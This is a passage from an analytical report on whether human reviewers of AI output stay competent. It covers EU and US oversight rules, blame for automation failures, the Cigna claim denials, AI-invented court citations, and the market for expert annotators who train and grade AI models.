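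Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how reviewers keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could do the work without it.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 percent. But if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the figure could be close to 30 percent, and the second reviewer adds little except cost. The rule also has a large exception for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems. They can do without the second reviewer where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

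### Later dates and unfinished guidance

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the rules will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and they do not include a shortage of reviewers.

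Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, an employer that buys a copy in 2029 would not have to assign a competent reviewer under Article 26. Many AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends in August 2030 in any case.

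The Omnibus also weakened a broader duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms. The Omnibus did not change the competence requirement in Article 26.

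There is still no guidance on what competence means. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but these cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Guidance on how to comply is to follow, and the Omnibus requires it to cover Articles 14 and 26.

Technical standards could fill part of the gap, since a company that follows an officially recognised one can presume it meets the matching part of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the Act, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI. The standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

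The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August as Part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents includes testing for automation bias and training material for overseers, but the only heading about reviewers' competency is under remote biometric identification. If the final version keeps this structure, a hospital or employer may have to decide for itself what makes a reviewer competent.

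### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

Under the Commission's draft, a system stays high-risk even if a person is involved in the decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. By contrast, a company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by having a person make the decision. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

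Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this protection is weak because, read literally, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid it. Regulators have tried to prevent this. European data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision. Britain's regulator said that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because someone has "rubberstamped" it.

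Courts have also looked at what the person actually contributes. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. That December the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan.

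These rulings give companies a reason to pay for real reviews, since a nominal one may not count. But Article 22 has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the company only has to offer a human review to people who ask for one. If a lender refused 50,000 applicants a year and 2 percent of them asked for a review, it would need people to do 1,000 reviews. Neither the article nor these two rulings specify how much training a reviewer should have.

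### Lawyers and clinicians in the United States

American rules more often name a profession. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, but they don't have to be AI experts. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read the rest of the contracts personally. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the association's model rules.

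Opinion 512 also allows lawyers who charge by the hour to bill for the time they spend instructing the AI and checking its draft, but not for the hours it saved. Being able to bill for review helps sustain demand for people who can do it. But a firm can't keep collecting the income from junior drafting that, in Garicano's account, used to cover the cost of training associates. Under the opinion, managers must train their lawyers and staff to use AI properly, but they don't have to hire juniors.

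Several states have passed such laws for healthcare. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. An Illinois law of August 2025 bans AI from providing therapy on its own and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. California's law for insurers, in force since January 2025, more specifically requires the reviewer to be competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues in the case, so a dermatologist might not qualify to review a refusal of heart surgery.

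| Rule | Who must review | What counts as competent | Provision for future reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | People the deployer assigns | Not defined | Training for assigned reviewers only |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone who can change the decision | Not defined in the article | None |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer responsible for the work | A law licence and a reasonable understanding of the tool | AI training for current lawyers and staff |
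| Arizona insurance law | The insurer's medical director | A medical licence and independent judgement | None |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional | The licence | None |

The rules that rely on a licence have an advantage, because someone else has already tested the reviewer. A licence also normally requires years of education and supervised practice, so these laws use a training system that already exists. But licensing boards only decide how well trained a new doctor or lawyer must be, and don't make anyone train a given number of them.

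### What Green found

Green's survey covers 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. They include laws and bills from around the world, official guidance, and documents about American tools that predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, and most of these also let people ask for a human review afterwards. Another 14 stress human discretion, such as a judge's freedom to ignore a risk score. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none provides a standard for telling whether a review is meaningful.

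All three approaches assume that people can recognise a bad recommendation. Green concludes that the great majority of research suggests they can't. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers with the authority to overrule an algorithm therefore won't necessarily do so in the right cases.

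Green's survey includes a more encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children. The survey also predates today's language models, and much of its evidence concerns predictions about people's future behaviour, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer can't look up. Green's conclusion is probably too pessimistic for AI work with checkable errors, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist. But in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong, which suggests that a licence and long practice are not enough either.

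Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then get public approval. Agencies would have to test reviewers' competence instead of assuming it. But a hospital system could satisfy such a rule with its present staff and still have nobody to replace them in fifteen years.

### Whether a legal duty keeps a profession going

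Defenders of mandates can reply that requiring expert review helps to create the supply of experts. If a qualified person has to review every denial of treatment, insurers must pay for qualified reviewers, and students can expect jobs. A mandate also keeps firms from dropping checks when reviewers become expensive, so pay can stay high long enough to attract new ones.

The demand these laws create depends on how long each review takes. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims a year and a doctor spends ten minutes on each. If each doctor works 1,700 hours a year, the insurer needs about ten doctors. At one minute per claim, it needs about one. Either would satisfy a law that requires only a doctor's decision, so the profession depends on the standard of care that regulators and courts enforce.

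These laws also create demand for senior experts in particular. Arizona's law requires the medical director to do the review, so a trainee who reads the file first saves the insurer less work than before AI, when someone had to prepare the case anyway. Law firms have more flexibility, because a partner can have an associate check an AI draft and then supervise the result, and the client pays for the associate's time. Each employer can still meet its legal duty by hiring a reviewer trained elsewhere, so a mandate doesn't remove the incentive to leave training to competitors.

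Radiology is a fair test of such mandates because American public insurers require a licensed doctor to do the final read of scans. Demand for radiologists has stayed high, as defenders of mandates would expect, but the limited number of residency places has held back supply.

American accountancy has had the opposite problem. Federal law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and states reserve audit opinions to licensed accountants. Demand was therefore secure, but for several years before 2023 fewer people took the licensing exam. Many in the profession blamed low starting pay, long hours and an education requirement that usually meant a fifth year of university. Reserving audit opinions to licensed accountants evidently didn't make the junior years attractive enough.

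Requiring a licensed person by law doesn't maintain that person's skill. Airliners must have licensed pilots in the cockpit, but keeping those pilots in practice took separate rules. Gan and Gan note that the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors when it called for more flying by hand.

A legislature that wanted a mandate to secure future reviewers would also have to support training, such as by publicly funding places or imposing a levy on firms that take on no juniors. Since 2025, many American states have instead tried to make accountancy easier to enter by letting candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of supervised work. This may well bring in more people, but it also makes the supply of auditors depend more on firms having useful work for beginners, and AI can now do much of that work.

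## Human sign-off without the ability to check

Laws that require a licensed reviewer guarantee a signature but not a careful check, so employers can keep complying even if competent reviewers become scarce. When an error gets through, the blame tends to fall on whoever signed.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and leaves the person to take the damage.

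### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

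A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse. But designers had decided what the instruments showed, and managers had ignored a recurring filter problem and had staff cut corners when testing valves.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, or lost lift. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is a basic flying skill, but the two junior pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. The nose also rose so far that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the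 warning came back, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the blame to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't use that time, then on paper only the pilot has failed. A company that sells an AI drafting tool "for review by a qualified lawyer" could make a similar argument about any error the lawyer misses.

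People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed its manufacturer. The operators couldn't see the fault, and investigators had established the cause after months of work before the public heard about it. Elish also studies how people assign blame, not how courts assign liability, so her cases don't show how often operators are held liable for a system's failure.

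### The Uber test car

When Elish was writing, prosecutors were still deciding whom to charge over the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the street. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* says the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake in such an emergency and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez looked back at the road about a second before impact. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup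 driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). Her lawyer argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car.

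The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, which took no rare skill, though Bainbridge's argument about attention suggests that Uber was asking for something people do badly. Uber also faced consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*), but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

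A reviewer's signature means little if the reviewer lacks enough time, information beyond the AI's own account, the power to refuse, or the expertise to recognise an error. Time is the easiest of these to measure.

ProPublica investigated PxDx, a system that long predates today's AI and that the American health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*). The denials took about 100 hours in total, which is about a third of what one doctor works in two months at 1,700 hours a year. At ten minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed about 176 doctors.

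*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." A lawsuit alleged that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month (Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health*, 2023). That would leave 8.5 seconds for each claim, even if she did nothing else at work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. Some claims may take little thought to deny, such as those with the wrong code, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't tell whether it is one of them.

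In March 2025 a federal judge let some customers' claims against Cigna go ahead, citing the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*). The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law, and the docket lists a dismissal order from August 2026 (Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*).

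### Invented citations

Failures of sign-off in court are easier to study because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving false material produced by generative AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet.

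Many of these cases involve no professional. In LawDistrict's analysis, 60 percent of the American cases came from people representing themselves (Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*). Of the 3,609 errors it reviewed, 53 percent were cases that don't exist, 20 percent were false quotations and 26 percent misdescribed real cases. A patient beginner can catch the first two kinds by looking up the citations. So a shortage of experts can't explain most of these errors, because the people who filed the papers mostly didn't look them up.

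The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 (National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions*, 2026). She held that submitting cases without reading them broke the rules whatever the explanation, though she did not object to lawyers using AI.

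Another New York lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court treated this as abandoning a duty that a lawyer can't delegate. It fined him jointly with his client and referred him to a disciplinary committee (Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out*, 2026). In Ontario, a lawyer who used fabricated citations had to pay $31,150 in costs to the province's law society (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

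Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for this year's decline, so the falling count doesn't show that lawyers check more carefully. The count may also miss errors that are harder to find. An opponent can discover an invented case in minutes, but a weak argument built on real cases may never get into the database.

In science, invented references were still increasing in early 2026. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes an audit of 500,000 papers in which the share with suspect references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Authors and referees had approved these papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented citations, and finds that journals catch only a fraction of such errors. The audit ends in March 2026, just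 before the number of court cases began to fall, so comparing the two doesn't establish that fines work and peer review doesn't.

### Consultants and doctors

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. Its report, on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers, cited academic works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The department had already published the report, so Deloitte's checks and its client's had both missed the errors. The department said the recommendations still stood. KPMG was similarly embarrassed in June 2026 by a report about AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be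 chock-full of...AI*).

Doctors have less legal guidance, because courts have decided few cases about following or overriding AI. American malpractice law generally requires doctors to give the care that a competent colleague would have given. In principle, a doctor who overrides AI to give standard care is fairly safe from liability even if the AI was right, while one who follows its advice to give unusual treatment risks being held liable.

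*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to judge invented cases in which a patient came to harm. They judged doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it, but doctors who rejected unusual advice got no similar benefit over those who accepted it. A doctor who can't tell whether the AI is right may therefore have a legal reason to agree with it.

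### What compliance records miss

Suppose ten lawyers at a firm each spend 1,700 hours a year reviewing AI-drafted documents and together sign 34,000 of them, which allows 30 minutes per document. If four retire without successors and the number of documents doubles, the remaining six have nine minutes for each. In both cases the firm can truthfully report that a qualified lawyer signed every document.

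An auditor could find this out by dividing hours by documents. Other weaknesses leave traces too, but a lack of expertise is much harder to see:

| What the reviewer lacks | How an auditor could tell |
|---|---|
| Time | Divide the hours worked by the cases signed |
| Independent information | Check whether the reviewer opened the original file or only the AI's summary |
| Power to refuse | Count rejections and see how many managers overruled |
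| Expertise | Plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches |

A reviewer who never learned to draft a contract might spend the full 30 minutes on each one, read the source documents and have the authority to reject the draft. The firm's records would look fine. If the AI is usually right, even a very low rejection rate would look normal. A shortage of experts could therefore last for years without appearing in compliance records, unless someone tested the reviewers.

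### Why hold the signer responsible

Defenders of sign-off can say that people check more carefully when they could lose money or their licence over an error. Suppose it takes five minutes to look up each of the 60 cases in a brief like the one in *Flycatcher*. At $300 an hour, the check costs $1,500, about 4 percent of what the lawyer had to pay. Even a lawyer who cared only about money should check the cases if the chance of getting caught with an invented one is above 4 percent.

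Some lawyers don't check even after a court has caught them. The *Flycatcher* lawyer repeated the mistake, and Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. But these examples are weak evidence about deterrence in general, because lawyers who started checking to avoid a fine don't appear in the database.

Liability gives reviewers much less reason to look for errors that may not be discovered for ten years, such as a badly drafted clause. It also can't help a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the error. That reviewer can refuse to sign, charge more for the risk, or leave the profession. If good reviewers leave because they don't want to answer for work they have no time to read, liability makes the shortage worse.

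The other argument for sign-off is that victims need someone to answer for the harm. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. A signature quickly identifies who is accountable, and a lawyer whose licence is at stake has a good reason to refuse when a manager wants a brief filed unread. But Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error, although errors by designers and managers are human errors too.

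### Making employers, developers or insurers pay

Employers hire reviewers and decide how much time they get and what they see, so making employers liable puts the cost on those who can fix most of these problems. Employers are often liable already. For example, a law firm generally has to compensate a client for a partner's negligence, and Deloitte paid the refund as a firm. The suit against Cigna was brought against the insurer, not the doctors who signed off. But people who never find out that unchecked work harmed them don't bring claims, so the employer pays them nothing.

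Developers could pay for faults in the AI itself. Under a revised EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it might help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software but not a company that signed a bad contract. Developer liability also gives hospitals and law firms little reason to train reviewers.

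Insurers, which see claims from many firms, could encourage better checking by charging less to firms whose reviewers catch planted errors. There seems to be no evidence yet that any insurer does this for AI work, or that one liability rule leads to fewer missed errors than another. Some American insurers have instead begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. A firm without cover would have to pay for its reviewers' mistakes itself, which might make it more careful, but its clients would be compensated only if it could afford to pay.

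## The market for experts who train and grade AI models

AI developers also need people who can tell good work from bad, and some pay them several hundred dollars an hour. Expert annotators are professionals who write, grade or correct material for training or testing AI models. Most work as freelancers for firms such as Mercor, which sell the material to developers. Developers are paying for the same judgement that reviewers need, but the resulting data may make those reviewers less necessary.

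### From a question to a training signal

At first, people trained chatbots by writing example replies and rating the chatbots' own attempts. This made the models sound clever but left them unreliable, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about the people who do this work. Models improved faster at programming because a computer can check whether code runs. A financial analysis has no such test, so developers have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what a good one should contain.

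The article follows a content marketer it calls Katya, who had lost work to AI. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people made up questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. On other projects, experts devise clinical cases or legal questions hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer (Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*).

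Suppose a developer wants its model to give safer advice about medicines, and asks a doctor for a realistic question that the model might get wrong. She writes: "I take warfarin, and I've just been prescribed co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection. Can I take both?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and this antibiotic can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor writes an ideal answer and then this rubric:

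| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 4 |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking the antibiotic | 3 |
| Explains that anyone who takes both needs an extra blood test within days | 2 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 1 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin without asking a doctor | −5 |

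After a second doctor reviews the rubric, the model answers the question four times, and another language model scores the answers. The first answer warns about bleeding and sends the patient to a pharmacist, so it gets 7 out of 10. The second warns about bleeding and lists the signs, but tells the patient to stop taking warfarin, so it gets 0. The other two get 5 and 4. The average is 4, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the second. The developer could instead keep the question out of training and use it to test the finished model.

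If the doctor spends three hours writing the rubric at $150 an hour, her work costs $450. In the same time she could have graded 36 answers herself, at five minutes each. A language model can apply her rubric to ten thousand answers, which brings the cost of her work below five cents per answer. However, the model will also repeat any mistake in the rubric across all of them. Her rubric doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, which affect whether this antibiotic is safe, so an answer that ignores them can still get full marks.

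### Firms and pay

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment platform for programmers. In November 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put its gross revenue at $3 billion a year (NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). Mercor pays contractors 60 to 70 percent of what it receives from customers, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

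Its rivals include Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which also began by recruiting programmers. Snorkel AI, a smaller competitor, was valued at $3.5 billion (CNA, *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). The business magazine Inc. Russia repeats TechCrunch's figures for two more competitors, Handshake and Micro1.

| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
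| Mercor | $20 billion (November 2026) | $3 billion gross (November 2026) | NDTV |
| Scale AI | About $29 billion (June 2025) | Not given | NDTV |
| Surge AI | About $24 billion (Forbes estimate, 2026) | Over $1 billion (2026 report) | NDTV, Dagens PS |
| Snorkel AI | $3.5 billion (September 2026) | Over $350 million (September 2026) | CNA |
| Handshake | Not given | Over $1 billion gross (2026) | Inc. Russia |
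| Micro1 | $500 million (September 2025) | $500 million gross (2026) | Inc. Russia |

The number of experts is less certain. Mercor claimed more than five million on its website in July 2026, Foody has said over 100,000, and about 30,000 reportedly work in a given week. Mercor says it pays out $4 million a day. That is about $930 a week for each of the 30,000, or a little over eight hours' work at the company's stated average of $111 an hour. Together they would do as much work as about 6,300 people working 40 hours a week. The estimate is rough because these figures come from different months, but it suggests that most experts do this as a side job and that Mercor takes few of their hours away from hospitals and law firms.

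The hourly rates below come from advertisements in 2026, as reported by Dagens PS, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

| Annotators | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 (October) | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
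| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| American doctors at Outlier, Scale AI's platform | Up to $180 (November) | Infobae |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 (October) | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 (October) | PYMNTS |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, at Outlier | Up to $7.50 (November) | Infobae |

The average for all AI trainers is much lower, at $31 an hour by Mercor's own count. Advertised rates also don't guarantee an income. Katya's first project stopped after two days and never restarted. Infobae describes a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work was offered under another name at $16 an hour.

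### Disputes

Several lawsuits depend on whether annotators are really independent contractors. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a California case about unpaid wages and expenses, Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying that they broke the law. Up to about $4.2 million of that would go to lawyers. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval.

In Texas, *White v. Mercor* alleges that the company wrongly treats lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors even though it sets their rates, controls their hours and monitors their screens. If courts agreed, platforms might have to offer experts steadier terms, and might also hire fewer of them.

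Data security is the other main dispute. After hackers breached Mercor in March 2026, contractors filed at least seven class actions within about a month. The suits allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims. Meta suspended its work with the company, but OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Plaintiffs also say that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Professionals who base tasks on their day jobs will find that risk hard to avoid, because the most realistic contract a lawyer has, for example, may belong to a client.

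### Who trains the annotators

This market makes expertise more valuable. A doctor who works for Mercor told Fast Company that it pays as much per hour as his medical job, Dagens PS reports. But such work is a weak reason to enter medicine, because a student who starts medical school now won't have a specialist's judgement until the 2030s, and nobody knows whether developers will still pay for it then.

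The platforms mostly select people who already have the skill. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. When Mercor pays a cardiologist, none of the money goes to the hospital that trained her. A law firm that trains juniors at a loss has the same problem when rivals hire them away, although experts who work for the platforms usually keep their day jobs.

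Some beginners get this work. Handshake recruits students and graduates, and bianet mentions people with new advanced degrees who can't find other jobs. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that one company misclassified thousands of college students and others. This evidence doesn't show that the beginners are on their way to becoming senior experts.

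Writing rubrics could teach workers a good deal, because they have to explain why one answer is better than another, but they would also need someone to tell them what they had missed. Workers' accounts suggest that they often don't get this feedback. One communications expert told bianet that starting out was isolating and that she got little human guidance. The client later cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when people ran over. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that most of Mercor's managers are young and inexperienced. A spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that Mercor has also caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. Contractors who do this get little practice, and the developer doesn't get the human judgement it paid for.

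None of these accounts measures what people learned. A platform could measure it by testing new annotators on answers with planted errors, then testing them again after six months. Other workers already review each task, so the platform could send the reviewers' comments to a random half of the annotators and see whether that half improved more.

### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues argue that experts who check AI work help to make themselves unnecessary, which they call the codifier's curse. In their model, the stock of knowledge available to AI, *K*, grows as follows:

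growth of *K* = *a* × *K* × *R* + *βT*

*R* is the time people spend on research and *a* is how productive that research is. *T* is the time people spend on work that data can't yet capture, including steering and checking AI. *β* is the capture rate, which is how efficiently digital systems turn this work into data. The curse is the term *βT*, which adds to knowledge whenever experts do their jobs, even if nobody does any research.

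More knowledge makes it cheaper to use an AI agent for a task. Suppose knowledge, *K*, starts at 100 and *βT* adds 5 a year. If we ignore research, *K* reaches 150 after ten years, and using an agent for each task costs a third less with the same computing power. Some tasks that only experts could do affordably will then be cheaper to automate.

Experts might all be better off if they refused to take part, but each has a reason to accept. Imagine 1,000 cardiologists who can each earn $20,000 from annotation, and suppose that each one who accepts lowers every cardiologist's future income by $50. Accepting is clearly worthwhile for any one of them. If all 1,000 accept, however, each earns $20,000 and loses $50,000. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. (Patients may still gain if the result is better or cheaper care.)

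Mercor (2025) takes a favorable view of much the same process, predicting that professionals will teach an agent a task once, "so the agent can do it a million times", and move on to more valuable work. According to Inc. Russia, the data seller Micro1 can also sell some of its datasets to several customers, at gross margins of 80 to 90 percent.

The term *βT* is too simple, though, because it gives every hour the same value. The hundredth rubric about warfarin would add as much knowledge as the first, and a beginner's hour would add as much as a specialist's. Developers evidently value some hours more than others, since they pay some lawyers $400 an hour. If models learn the common lessons first, each additional hour of annotation should add less unless developers keep finding people with rarer knowledge.

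Demand seems to be shifting toward harder work that requires experts. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that developers want harder, higher-stakes data than before. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform, PYMNTS reports. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest version of ChatGPT sometimes solves them in half an hour (Dagens PS).

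Foody is more hopeful. In PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), he says that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mercor's revenue roughly tripled between February and November 2026, so the curse has not yet reduced total demand. There may also be a lot left to codify. The public tests counted in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5 percent, though the count leaves out private training data, which may cover far more. Even if the market grows, specialists can still lose work once models have learned their field.

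### How much grading models do

In the warfarin example, a model grades using a rubric that people wrote. AI is also taking over some of the checks on the experts' own work. At Snorkel, thousands of specialised models and agents help create and vet data, and Ratner says they do much of the labour-intensive quality control. He still expects all useful training data to need some human input for the foreseeable future. Micro1 already generates some data, such as descriptions of videos, without people.

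Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference, the cost of running AI models, as on employees' salaries. The experts are contractors, so their pay is not part of those salaries, and the ratio does not show that machines have mostly replaced them. Mercor had about 400 employees in mid-2026. Even if they cost $300,000 each, inference would come to $360 million a year, while contractors would receive 60 to 70 percent of $3 billion, or at least $1.8 billion. On these assumptions, Mercor spends at least five times as much on human experts as on running models.

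### Signs of scarcity in pay

Annotation pay could reveal a shortage earlier than salaries do, because platforms set a new rate for each project and often pay specifically for finding errors. If pay for checking rose in fields that fewer juniors had entered, that would suggest competent reviewers were becoming scarce.

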